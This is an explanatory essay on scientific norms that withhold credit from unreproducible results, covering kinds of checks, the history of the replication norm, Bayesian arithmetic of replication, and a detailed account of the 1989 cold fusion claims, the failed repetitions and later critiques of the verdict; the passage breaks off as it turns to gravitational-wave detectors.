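# Scientific norms that withhold credit from results others cannot reproduce

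## What it means to repeat a result, and why science asks for it

Scientists usually treat a new finding as provisional until someone other than its discoverers has checked it. The checker may repeat the whole experiment, rerun the original analysis, or at least look through the data. In many fields this expectation has become a norm that a result earns little credit if others try to reproduce it and fail, or if its discoverers give them no means of trying. Some journals, funders and governments have written versions of the norm into formal rules.

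Such a norm can lead to two kinds of error. A *wrong acceptance* occurs when a flawed or false result passes the check and receives credit. A *wrong refusal* occurs when scientists withhold credit from a sound result, perhaps because the second laboratory botched the experiment or nobody could afford to run it twice. A stricter rule tends to reduce wrong acceptances and add wrong refusals, so a particular rule can be bad even if replication is valuable in general. Whether the rule is good depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does.

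The same problem arises in AI debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. If one system makes an argument that neither its opponent nor the judge can rerun, the judge needs a policy on whether to give it any weight.

### One study, checked three ways

Researchers have often used "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably. The Center for Open Science, which runs large checks of published research, concedes in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. It now classifies checks by what the checker keeps and changes. In a *computational reproduction*, the checker uses the same data and analysis. In a *robustness check*, the checker tries other justifiable analyses on the same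 data. In a *replication*, the checker uses independent data to address the same question.

In an invented study, a psychologist recruits 200 students and randomly assigns half of them to walk for twenty minutes before memorising a list of 30 words, while the other half sit in a waiting room. The walkers recall 13.1 words on average and the sitters 12.0. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that if walking had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. The psychologist reports that a short walk improves memory.

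In a computational reproduction, a colleague downloads the data file and the analysis script, runs the script, and looks for 13.1 and 12.0 in the output. If the psychologist mistyped a number or computed the published figures from an older version of the file, the colleague will find out. But if a line in the script scores every missing answer sheet as zero, running it again gives the same wrong averages, and the colleague will notice the mistake only by reading the code. Rerunning the script also can't show whether the result depended on which 200 students happened to be chosen, or whether those students existed.

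The robustness check varies choices that the psychologist could reasonably have made differently. Suppose the published analysis left out eleven students who had "not followed instructions". A second analyst puts them back, and the difference shrinks to half a word, which chance could easily produce. The claim now depends on whether those eleven students should have been left out. This is the check that exposes a result which holds under one analysis and few others, including when the researchers picked that analysis because it came out well. But every alternative analysis uses the same 200 rows, so all of them can miss a fault in the data, such as a lucky sample, a badly built test or fabrication.

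For the replication, a team at another university recruits 400 new students. *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* (Fidler and Wilcox 2018) describes the psychologist Stefan Schmidt's view that what a replication can rule out depends on what the new team varies. Changing only the participants guards against sampling error, meaning chance differences in who was originally selected. Changing the setting and the way memory is measured guards against artefacts of the first laboratory and against fraud. But if the original walkers guessed the purpose of the study and tried harder, a second team that copies the instructions word for word will copy that problem too, and may well "confirm" an effect of walking that is really an effect of expectation.

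These checks can disagree. The Center warns that a successful reproduction does not by itself imply a successful replication. A successful replication does not imply a successful reproduction either, since the claim about walking could be true and replicate even though the psychologist made up the data.

A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed rerun, because no two experiments are the same in every respect. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Any choice relies on a theory about which features of the original mattered, and that theory may be wrong. The sociologist Harry Collins generalised this difficulty as the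 "experimenters' regress": to know whether someone ran an experiment well, one must know whether it gave the correct result, but to know the correct result one needs a well-run experiment.

Fidler and Wilcox describe a case in which scientists escaped the regress. After several teams failed to find that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability, the effect's discoverer, Frances Rauscher, objected that they had tested spatial recognition, whereas her claim concerned a different category of spatial skill. The objection could have been an evasion, but researchers could test it. Collins's critic Allan Franklin makes a similar point about instruments, which experimenters can check separately from the disputed result. The regress seems to be most serious where nobody has an independent way to tell a competent attempt from an incompetent one.

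### What scientists withhold when they withhold credit

The sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that scientists do not own their discoveries in any ordinary sense. Once they publish a discovery, anyone may use it, and they keep only recognition and esteem. Withholding credit is therefore a serious penalty. Credit takes several forms, which different people give at different times. An editor publishes the paper, other researchers cite it, a funder pays for the next study, and eventually a ministry bases a policy on the finding or another laboratory builds on it.

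The relative harm of rejecting a sound claim and accepting a false one changes between publication and use, so the same standard of proof is unlikely to suit both stages. An editor who refuses to publish a sound claim may keep it from everyone who could have tested it. A health ministry that accepts a false claim may give thousands of people a useless treatment.

In *Replicability of Experiment*, the philosopher John Norton (2021) describes a case in which repeating a result helped get a paper published. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren sent the *Lancet* their full account of a link between a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and stomach inflammation and ulcers. The editors wanted to print it but could not find reviewers who believed it, since most doctors assumed bacteria could not live in stomach acid. Skirrow, a contact of Marshall and Warren, had the work repeated in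 his own laboratory, got similar results and told the journal, which soon published the paper unaltered. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The norm worked well in this case, but it depended on one willing colleague with a suitable laboratory.

### Boyle, Popper and Merton

The demand that others be able to see a result for themselves goes back at least to the English natural philosopher Robert Boyle, who experimented around 1660 with an air pump that used a piston to draw air out of a glass vessel. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes Boyle's programme, in which an experience that only one man had witnessed could not establish a matter of fact. The early trials took place in the public rooms of the Royal Society, and Boyle named the spectators of the most important experiments and gave their qualifications. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) quotes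 his defence of this practice, which draws on the law. One witness is not enough to convict a man of murder, but two witnesses of equal credit ordinarily are, because two testimonies that are each only probable may together amount to "a moral certainty".

Boyle also wrote up the experiments in great detail so that readers could perform them, but hardly anyone did. The pump was expensive and unreliable, and it leaked. Shapin traces working or probable examples to only six places in the decade after its invention, and Boyle admitted several years later that he had heard of just one or two other pumps fit for use. Though a founder of the norm, Boyle persuaded most readers without replication, through what Shapin calls "virtual witnessing". His reports gave so much detail, including failed trials and leaks, that readers could picture the experiments and felt no need to repeat them.

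Later practice has been just as mixed. Fidler and Wilcox cite the historian Friedrich Steinle, who found that nobody doubted Otto von Guericke's vacuum experiments of the 1650s. Other people could scarcely have repeated them, but large audiences had watched. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which went against accepted theory. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the two physicists won a Nobel Prize within about a year.

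In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper gave the norm its best-known philosophical statement. He held that an event nobody can produce again has no significance for science, however certain the observer feels about it. He remarked that experimental physicists all know of effects that appear in a laboratory for a while and then vanish, and that no serious physicist would publish one as a discovery without being able to tell others how to produce it. This condition is weaker than people sometimes think. Popper required that others be able to test a claim, but he did not require an actual replication before scientists accepted it.

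Merton described this checking as a social institution. One of the four norms he listed for scientists was "organized skepticism", which meant suspending judgement and examining claims by evidence and logic, whoever makes them. He also thought fraud was nearly absent from science, and credited this more to exacting scrutiny by fellow experts than to any special honesty among scientists. This explanation assumes that experts do check each other's work. Fidler and Wilcox report that published replication studies were virtually absent from many fields when researchers began to count them, so Merton's argument depends mostly on the threat of a check.

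### How well a single replication sorts true claims from false

The value of an actual check depends on three quantities. The *base rate* is the share of claims in a field that are true before anyone checks them. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The third quantity is the probability that a false claim passes by luck. Tyner and colleagues, like many replicators, count a replication as successful if it gives a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of an effect that does not exist gives a significant result one time in twenty. Half of those results are in the opposite direction from the original, so a false claim passes about 2.5% of the time.

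Suppose a field has published 100 claims, 50 of which are true, and other teams try to replicate each one in a study with 80% power.

| | Replication passes | Replication fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False claims | 1.25 | 48.75 | 50 |
| All claims | 41.25 | 58.75 | 100 |
| Share that are true | 97% | 17% | 50% |

If scientists credit only the claims that pass, they credit about 41, of which 97% are true, and refuse credit to about 59, of which 17% are true. Here they rarely credit a false claim, but they refuse credit to ten of the fifty true ones because the second study missed a real effect.

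The *likelihood ratio* expresses the same thing for a single claim. It is how much more probable an outcome is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A pass has a probability of 80% for a true claim and 2.5% for a false one, which gives a ratio of 32. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it, so even odds become 32 to 1, or 97%. For a failure the ratio is 20% over 97.5%, about 0.21, and even odds fall to roughly 1 to 5. A pass therefore moves a reader a good deal further than a failure does. (The figures assume that the power really is 80%, and it will be lower if the true effect is smaller than the one the team planned for.)

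The share of claims that are true matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 10 of the 100 claims are true, then with the same replications, 78% of the claims that pass are true, as are only 2% of those that fail. If 80 are true, 99% of the passes are true, but so are 45% of the failures. A no-credit rule therefore does little harm in a field full of doubtful claims, but in a field of mostly sound ones, nearly half the claims it denied credit would be true.

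### Why a second result must be able to fail for its own reasons

Repeated checks can in principle settle a question that a single check can't. Fidler and Wilcox describe an example by Brian Earp and David Trafimow in which a researcher's admirer starts out believing that a result is fifty times more likely to be true than false. Ten replications then fail, none of them decisive, with likelihood ratios between 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying the initial odds by all ten ratios lowers them from 50 to 0.54, so the admirer should now think the result is more likely false than true.

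Multiplying in this way is valid only if the ten studies' errors are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the next no more likely. Boyle's two witnesses are worth more than one because they are unlikely to make the same mistake separately. A second witness who only heard the story from the first adds no independent evidence. Norton makes the corresponding point about experiments. If a different operator gets the same result, that result was not due solely to something the first operator did. Getting it again with different materials likewise shows that it was not due solely to the original materials, but neither repeat tests whatever it shares with the first experiment.

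The effect can be large. If ten of the 50 false claims in the table come from a flaw in the procedure, such as walkers guessing what the psychologist hoped for, a team that copies the procedure will "find" each of those ten effects 80% of the time, as often as a real one. The first round of replications then passes 40 true claims, eight that rest on the flaw and one fluke, so 82% of the claims that pass are true instead of 97%. A second round with the same procedure raises the figure only to 83%, while a second round with a new procedure that lacks the flaw raises it to 99%.

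## Cold fusion in 1989: the claim and the attempts to repeat it

At a University of Utah press conference on 23 March 1989, two chemists, Stanley Pons of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a glass flask. A practical version would have given the world cheap and almost unlimited energy. The equipment was simple, and within hours scientists in many countries began trying to repeat the experiment. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a review for the US Department of Energy by an Energy Research Advisory Board panel of about twenty scientists, estimated that the effort had cost several tens of millions of dollars in the United States alone.

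### The cell and the reported heat

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. Nuclei repel each other, so bringing them close enough to fuse normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons hoped that palladium could bring them close enough without such heat. The metal absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, including deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton.

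Fleischmann and Pons's cell was a vacuum-walled flask of heavy water (water made with deuterium) and a lithium salt to help it conduct. The cathode (the negative electrode) was a palladium rod, and the anode was a platinum wire wound around it. The current split the heavy water into oxygen and deuterium, and some of the deuterium entered the palladium. In *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, Fleischmann and Pons (1989) argued that packing deuterium this tightly by other means would take an astronomical pressure, and that nuclei so closely packed might collide often enough to fuse.

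The flask was also a calorimeter, a device for measuring heat. It stood in a water bath at a fixed temperature, and the warmer it became relative to the bath, the faster it lost heat. An experimenter who knows the rate of heat loss, in watts per degree of difference, can calculate the cell's heat output from its temperature. To find this rate, the experimenter switches on a small heater of known power inside the cell and measures how far the temperature rises.

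Fleischmann and Pons then compared this output with the heat that the current should produce. The input power is the voltage times the current, but part of it is used to split the water and leaves the cell with the gas. To account for this, they subtracted 1.54 volts from the cell voltage. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp, for instance, takes in 5 watts and should produce 3.46 watts of heat, so a reading of 4 watts would count as 0.54 watts of "excess heat". The calculation assumes that the deuterium and oxygen don't recombine inside the cell, since recombination would release that energy as heat. Fleischmann and Pons reported that the amount of heavy water they had to add over time fitted this assumption.

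Fleischmann and Pons found that excess heat rose with the current and with the volume of palladium. A rod 4 millimetres thick and 10 centimetres long gave 1.75 watts at a moderate current. At the highest current they reported more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium, and said such heat had lasted over 120 hours. They thought it "inconceivable that this could be due to anything but nuclear processes". In one run, part of the cathode melted, and the cell and part of the fume cupboard were wrecked.

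Some of the most striking figures were extrapolations. The largest output in their table, 26.8 watts, came from a rod 1.25 centimetres long, and they had multiplied the result by eight to represent a 10-centimetre rod. They also put one cell at 1,224% of break-even, where power out equals power in, but a published correction cut this to 308%. Even the corrected figure assumed a cell voltage of 0.5 volts, which Nathan Lewis, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), thought was about six times too low, according to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*.

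### What the first paper left out

In their eight-page "preliminary note", Fleischmann and Pons promised full experimental details elsewhere. They did not explain how they had prepared the palladium or how much deuterium it had absorbed. They mentioned their calibration methods but gave no calibration data and no error estimates for the heat. They reported no control cells for the heat measurements. A cell filled with ordinary water, or one with a platinum cathode, should have shown no fusion, so excess heat there would have pointed to a fault in the method. The only such control they reported was a platinum cell for the tritium measurements.

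Pons and Fleischmann had sent a shorter version of their paper to *Nature*. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* recounts that when the journal's editor, John Maddox, asked for more details, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew the paper.

Other laboratories had to guess how the Utah experiment was done. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account in Caltech's own magazine, *Engineering & Science*, reports that Lewis's group first tried perchloric acid in the heavy water and then planned to use lithium perchlorate, both of which were wrong. The group learned the right ingredient from a much-faxed copy of the paper about a week after the announcement. It worked out a treatment for the palladium from Fleischmann's older publications, and later estimated the size of the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale. On 19 April a rumour spread that the electrodes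 had to be cast, so the group spent the night casting palladium. It later learned that Fleischmann and Pons had used ordinary extruded wire.

### The missing neutrons

The strongest early objection needed no new experiment. Two deuterium nuclei almost always fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and a proton, and releases 4.03 MeV.

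Each reaction releases an average of 3.65 MeV, or about 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so it requires 1 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³), or about 1.7 trillion, reactions every second. Half of them release a neutron, so each watt produced comes with roughly 850 billion neutrons a second.

The 4-millimetre rod that gave 1.75 watts should therefore have emitted about 1.5 trillion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons calculated about 40,000 for a rod of the same size at the same current, nearly 40 million times too few. The panel put the gap at a factor of a billion. Physics Today got a similar figure by comparing the neutrons with the highest heat output, over 10 watts per cubic centimetre. By any of these estimates, known fusion reactions could have supplied only a negligible part of the heat.

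Charles Barnes, a Caltech physicist, realised after his group had put its first cell in a detector that nobody had taken adequate precautions against radiation. A real watt of fusion would have set off the laboratory's radiation alarms at once, and Barnes observed that Fleischmann and Pons had survived their experiments.

Fleischmann and Pons recognised the mismatch in their paper and attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. One suggestion was that the deuterium nuclei formed helium-4 and the metal somehow absorbed the energy as heat. Normally, only about one reaction in ten million forms helium-4, and it releases a powerful gamma ray. The suggested process would still leave helium behind, and nobody had confirmed finding any by November. Another possibility was that nearly every reaction produced tritium. But the panel calculated that the fast tritium nuclei would then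 strike deuterium nuclei and release about 100 million neutrons a second per watt, still far more than anyone had seen.

### The disputed gamma-ray peak

Fleischmann and Pons offered separate evidence that their cells emitted neutrons. Hydrogen in water gives off a 2.22 MeV gamma ray when it captures a neutron. They published a gamma-ray spectrum, recorded above the water bath, with a peak at about that energy.

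Richard Petrasso and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured what such a peak should look like by putting a known neutron source in water. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989) described how the Utah peak differed in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*. The Utah peak was about half as wide as the narrowest peak that type of detector could produce. It also lacked the "Compton edge", a step in the counts at 1.99 MeV caused by gamma rays that leave only part of their energy in the detector. The background around the peak was too low, given that natural radioactivity produces several lines nearby.

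Fleischmann and Pons responded with a fuller spectrum in which the peak was at 2.5 MeV, an energy they could not match to any known process. The MIT group argued that the pair had misidentified a natural thallium line and so had the energy scale wrong. On the corrected scale the peak was at about 2.8 MeV, and the group attributed it to a defect in the instrument. In the new spectrum, readings at 2.22 MeV were the same over a cell as over a sink five metres away. The MIT group calculated from this that the cell could have emitted at most 400 neutrons a second, a hundredth of the original claim.

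Other Utah scientists then brought detectors into Pons's own laboratory. They found nothing above background in 67 hours of neutron counting and 831 hours of gamma-ray measurements, with several cells running. The panel considered the original gamma-ray signal an artefact of the apparatus. Petrasso's group was able to check that signal without repeating the whole experiment, because they needed only the published spectrum and a neutron source.

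### Caltech, MIT and Harwell

Lewis's group at Caltech tried an unusually wide range of conditions. They baked palladium in a vacuum to drive out gas, ran the current backwards to make the surface porous, and tested cast metal, very pure wire, and palladium from a Texas laboratory that had reported excess heat. One cell with rods like those used in Utah ran for more than 450 hours in front of the neutron and gamma-ray detectors, while identical cells ran in calorimeters. The neutron detector, which Caltech physicists had built to study reactions in stars, was about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's. The group's 1989 paper in *Nature*, *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium*, reported no evidence of excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium.

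The Caltech chemists also built a close copy of the Utah cell, with several holes in the cap for thermometers. Fleischmann and Pons had relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid. In the copy, some parts of the liquid were warmer than others despite vigorous bubbling, so the calculated heat depended on where the thermometer was.

Albagli and colleagues at MIT ran two matched cells for about 200 hours, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water. They found that the palladium had absorbed about 0.75 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, which they considered near the maximum, but they saw no excess heat. Their calorimeter could detect about 40 milliwatts, and Fleischmann and Pons had reported 79 milliwatts for a rod of the same thickness at the same current, so the margin was only a factor of two. They also had to correct for a slow drift as the cells lost liquid. The neutron test was much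 more decisive, because the claimed emission would have raised the count on one detector to 650 times the background.

At Harwell, Britain's atomic energy laboratory, David Williams and others tested palladium rods, ribbons, beads and cast pieces in 11 heavy-water cells, some of which ran for up to 33 days. According to the panel's table they also ran 14 control cells with ordinary water or platinum. They found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days with the same result, and a June summary of the department's laboratories for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) recorded that Sandia had also met "unexpected" false neutron signals along the way. (Whether these cells met the conditions that the effect was supposed to need is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

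### The early confirmations

Several laboratories reported success, some within three weeks of the announcement. The table lists the main reports and their status by November.

| Group | Reported result | Status by November 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Neutrons | Withdrawn: the detector gave false readings when the temperature changed |
| Texas A&M (Martin) | 20–80% excess heat | Withdrawn on 19 June, during a visit by panel members |
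| Frascati, Italy | Neutron bursts from titanium in deuterium gas | The laboratory had not been able to confirm its own result |
| Los Alamos | Neutron bursts from about 30% of titanium and palladium samples | Not withdrawn, but two attempts to repeat it failed |
| Texas A&M (Appleby) | 6–30% excess heat | Not withdrawn |
| Texas A&M (Bockris) | 5–25% excess heat in 3 of 10 cells; tritium in some cells | Not withdrawn |
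| Stanford (Huggins) | 10–30% excess heat | Not withdrawn |
| Minnesota (Oriani) | 2–21% excess heat in 2 of 3 cells | Not withdrawn |
| Bhabha centre, India | Neutrons and tritium | Not withdrawn |

Most of the withdrawals involved mistakes that a second laboratory could identify. In long telephone calls, Lewis and Barnes went through other researchers' experiments with them step by step. They traced some neutron counts to heat-sensitive detectors, and the helium some groups reported was consistent with ordinary laboratory air.

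The remaining heat claims were harder to dismiss. The Stanford group and two Texas groups had told Physics Today that they saw excess heat with heavy water and none with ordinary water, a comparison missing from the Utah paper. The overall results were also mixed. In the panel's tables of published and unpublished heat measurements, 26 groups found no excess heat and 16, including Fleischmann and Pons, found some in at least a few cells.

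### From Baltimore to the panel's verdict

On 20 April, Nature's *Consensus on cold fusion still elusive* (1989) described many questions as still unanswered. Six days later Fleischmann and Pons testified before a congressional committee, where the University of Utah's president suggested that the government contribute at least $25 million towards a cold fusion institute.

On 1 May the American Physical Society held a special session in Baltimore. Lewis presented Caltech's negative results and the errors that could mimic excess heat. Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist who served on the Energy Department's panel, explained the theoretical problems and spoke of "incompetence and perhaps delusion". Most of the later speakers had found nothing either. Stephen Kellogg, a Caltech physicist who was there, thought he had watched the affair peak and begin to decline.

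Chemists received the claim more favorably a week later at the Electrochemical Society's meeting in Los Angeles, where several groups reported excess heat. But at the same meeting, Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements, though they still maintained that they had observed excess heat.

By July Maddox was ready to call cold fusion an illusion. In Nature's *End of cold fusion in sight* (1989) he ruled it out as a commercial source of power, but he wrote that the negative results did not prove the original observations grossly mistaken. He also argued that excess heat alone, from such complicated cells, would not have convinced anyone of fusion. The reports of nuclear particles had made the claim worth attention, so he considered the retreat on them more serious than Fleischmann and Pons admitted.

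The panel's draft interim report appeared the same month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, the panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and thought that no special programmes or research centres were justified "at the present time". The full Energy Research Advisory Board approved the final report unanimously on 8 November. In it the panel reached five conclusions:

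1. The excess-heat results did not present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy would come from the phenomena attributed to cold fusion.
2. Most groups measuring heat had found neither excess heat nor fusion products, and no group had found products in proportion to its heat. The experiments therefore did not present convincing evidence "to associate the reported anomalous heat with a nuclear process".
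3. The early reports of very few neutrons, such as those from Steven Jones at Brigham Young University, who had seen no heat, had no apparent use for energy but would be scientifically interesting if confirmed. More sensitive experiments had found nothing, and the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive".
4. What scientists knew about hydrogen in solids gave no support to cold fusion.
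5. Fusion of this kind at room temperature would be "contrary to all understanding gained of nuclear reactions in the last half century" and would require an entirely new nuclear process.

The panel recommended against any special funding, and so against dedicated programmes or centres. It was, however, "sympathetic toward modest support for carefully focused and cooperative experiments" within the existing funding system. Its other four recommendations concerned how to do the work:

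- Research on heat should concentrate on confirming or disproving the excess, using closed cells that recombine all the gas, alternative calorimeters, well-characterised materials that groups exchange with each other, and careful error estimates.
- Anyone attributing heat to fusion should look for fusion products in the same cell at the same time, and find them at matching levels.
- Researchers should investigate the reports of excess tritium.
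- Groups looking for very low levels of neutrons should collaborate to improve their detectors and reduce the background.

The panel nearly left out the preamble to these conclusions. Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist and co-chairman who had just won a Nobel Prize, argued for it on the last day the panel met and wrote most of it. In it, the panel first observed that scientists can usually confirm or disprove a simple experiment within a few months, because discoverers claim that their results are reproducible. Even the strongest proponents of cold fusion agreed that the experiments were not consistent or reproducible, and they did not know why. Yet "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary". Proponents could discount any good experiment that found nothing by saying it had simply not worked, and any theoretical objection by saying that the right theory had not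 yet been found. The panel therefore could not "state categorically" that all the claims had been convincingly proved or disproved, and offered its conclusions as a judgement "on balance".

Ramsey told Physics Today that the panel had chosen the word "persuasive" deliberately: "That's not to say it's untrue." When a member of the Board questioned him, he agreed that only a very small fraction of the experiments remained unexplained.

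The preamble describes a version of Collins's experimenters' regress, and a rough calculation shows how it affects the weight of Harwell's result. If the effect is real and appears at random in three cells out of ten, as in Bockris's laboratory, the chance that all 11 of Harwell's cells would show nothing is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. Harwell's result alone would then be strong evidence against the effect. But if the effect requires some unknown condition that Harwell never met, all 11 cells would fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than a single cell.

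### Three grounds for refusing credit

Scientists had three different reasons for rejecting the claim, and people often run them together under the heading "nobody could replicate it".

The first ground was failed repetition. Besides the count of groups, the panel noted that when a successful group sent its cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually did not confirm the heat. Panel members did not see a running cell that was supposedly producing excess heat at the time on any of their visits. Proponents blamed the failures on differences in the metal, the current or the running time, but the panel could find no such difference between successful and unsuccessful groups. By the reasoning in the panel's own preamble, however, failed repetition could not settle the matter.

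The second objection came from nuclear theory. The panel calculated that in ordinary deuterium gas, fusion would occur about once a year in a mass of gas equal to the Sun. The atoms are further apart inside palladium than in the gas, at least 0.17 nanometres compared with 0.074, yet the claims required rates 40 to 50 orders of magnitude higher. They also required fusion without its usual products, which the panel regarded as a separate and equally surprising claim. Such a strong objection can make new data seem hardly worth reading. New Energy Times, a website critical of the panel, quotes the panel member John Schiffer as writing of one batch of positive results that he did not take any of the data seriously and was inclined to ignore it. But the objection applies only to fusion as the cause of the heat. Some cells might have given off unexplained heat for another reason, and the panel accepted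 that a few reported bursts were "presently not understood".

The third ground was missing controls and poor measurement, and it applied to the positive reports whether or not anyone repeated them. Panel members found such problems in every positive report they could study in detail. No group had run similar numbers of test and control cells, though the effect appeared in only some test cells. Few groups had estimated their errors properly. The common calibration method tended to overestimate heat, and a calibration error of a few per cent would have invalidated nearly all the claims. The allowance for escaping gas was another weak point, because the excess heat was usually smaller than the allowance. In the original paper, the excess was larger than the allowance in only two of nine cells, and only slightly. Repeating the experiment with the same open cell and calibration would not have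 removed these faults.

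## Whether the cold fusion verdict was justified

Within about a year of the Utah press conference, most physicists regarded cold fusion as an embarrassment. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists reached this verdict badly. In their view, most of the 1989 attempts did not count as replications because the experimenters had no proper protocol to follow. They also think scientists judged too quickly and ignored what would be lost by wrongly dismissing a source of cheap, clean energy.

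Two of the paper's three authors, Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler, have a stake in the answer because they belong to an MIT team working in the US government's current research programme on cold fusion. They disclose this and call their history "partial" in both senses of the word. The third, Huw Price, is a philosopher at Cambridge. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) mentions that a journal rejected a paper Price co-authored on attitudes to cold fusion, apparently this one.

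They are nearly certain that scientists handled the risk of error badly, though they do not claim that anyone has proved cold fusion. They think it highly probable that scientists threw away some interesting science, and they see a "significant" but hard-to-assess probability that an important technology was lost.

### Whether the 1989 attempts were replications

Messinger and colleagues hold that a genuine replication needs a complete protocol and matching conditions, with any departures made deliberately. Hardly any attempt in 1989 met this standard, because Fleischmann and Pons had left so much out of their first paper. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who had early access to Fleischmann, told Messinger and colleagues that the best early documentation was probably the patent application. The application became public about a year after the announcement, and even it was "woefully short"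 on detail.

Popper required discoverers to be able to tell others how to produce an effect, and Fleischmann and Pons had not done so. The missing protocol is a good reason to doubt that the failed replications refuted their claim, but an equally good reason not to have believed it in the first place. It supports a verdict of "untested" over "false", and an untested claim of this size has not yet earned credit.

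Michael McKubre, an electrochemist who spent much of his career on cold fusion, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one exact replication. A team led by Lonchampt had set out in the 1990s to copy the Utah experiment. It reported success, with excess heat of at most 5% of the input power below 70°C, about 10% between 70°C and 99°C, and up to 150% at boiling. The team put the calorimeter's error at no more than 1%.

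But an exact copy of the open Utah cell has the same weaknesses. At boiling, for instance, droplets of liquid can escape with the steam, and anyone who counts them as evaporated will overestimate the heat. Lonchampt's result makes it less likely that Fleischmann and Pons simply misread their instruments, but it is much weaker evidence that their method was sound.

On whether the verdict was hasty, Messinger and colleagues note that the Caltech physicist David Goodstein dated the field's expulsion from mainstream science to the Baltimore meeting, five weeks after the announcement. Not all scientists rejected the field, however. At a workshop in October 1989, the physicist Edward Teller argued for continuing the work as pure science. The workshop's two co-chairs, one of whom, John Appleby, had himself reported excess heat, said that artefacts and errors could not explain the effects. The theorist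 Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate, worked on possible mechanisms without first deciding whether the Utah chemists were right.

The stronger part of the complaint concerns what happened after the verdict. In March 1990 a *Nature* editor, David Lindley, wondered in print whether "a measure of unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. By 1994, Goodstein wrote, refereed journals almost never published papers on it, so the work escaped normal criticism. Cold fusion researchers felt besieged and were reluctant to criticise each other, and he wrote that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. Scientists who do not believe a claim can still read new papers about it. If they stop reading, they cannot discover that they were wrong, and the research they ignore is likely to get worse.

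### How much one failed cathode proves

According to a 2017 lecture by Hagelstein, which Messinger and colleagues cite, Fleischmann and Pons said in 1989 that they found excess heat in 10–20% of their cathodes, whereas MIT's well-known failure to reproduce the result involved a single cathode. Readers could not have learned the 10–20% rate from the Utah paper, because all nine heat measurements in its table were positive and it reported no failures.

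Suppose the effect is real and appears at random in 15% of cathodes. A sound test of one cathode will then find nothing 85% of the time. If the effect is not real, the test will find nothing almost every time, so the likelihood ratio for a null result is about 0.85. A reader who gave the effect a 50% chance of being real should lower that only to 46% after one null result.

Testing more cathodes raises the chance of seeing the effect, but slowly. The chance that *n* cathodes all show nothing is 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 19, so a laboratory would have to test 19 cathodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. The table gives the same figures for other rates and for Harwell's 11 heavy-water cells.

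| Share of cathodes that work | Chance that one shows nothing | Chance that 11 show nothing | Cathodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | 29 |
| 15% | 85% | 17% | 19 |
| 20% | 80% | 9% | 14 |

On these figures MIT's heat measurement was almost worthless as a refutation, and even Harwell's was only moderately strong.

Counting laboratories doesn't help much either. The 1989 panel listed 26 groups that found no excess heat and 16 that found some. If each group had tested three cathodes and 15% of cathodes worked, about 39% of the groups, or 16 out of 42, would have seen heat at least once. The match is a coincidence, since groups tested different numbers of cathodes. Still, a real but sporadic effect would produce a mixed record like this one, and so would a measurement error that affected 15% of cathodes. Groups could have distinguished the two explanations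 only by running enough control cells, and none had done so.

The calculation also assumes that cathodes succeed or fail at random. At the end of 1993 the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi described American and Japanese data suggesting otherwise. In these data, heat never appeared when the palladium held fewer than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and almost always appeared above that. MIT's cathode had reached about 0.75. If the threshold is real, even 19 cathodes prepared in MIT's way would all have failed. But a recipe that almost always works should have convinced sceptical laboratories within a few years, and this one did not.

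### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

A believer in cold fusion can always say that a cell that showed no effect was not a proper test. Harry Collins based his account of the experimenters' regress on an earlier dispute of this kind, over claims to have detected gravitational waves.

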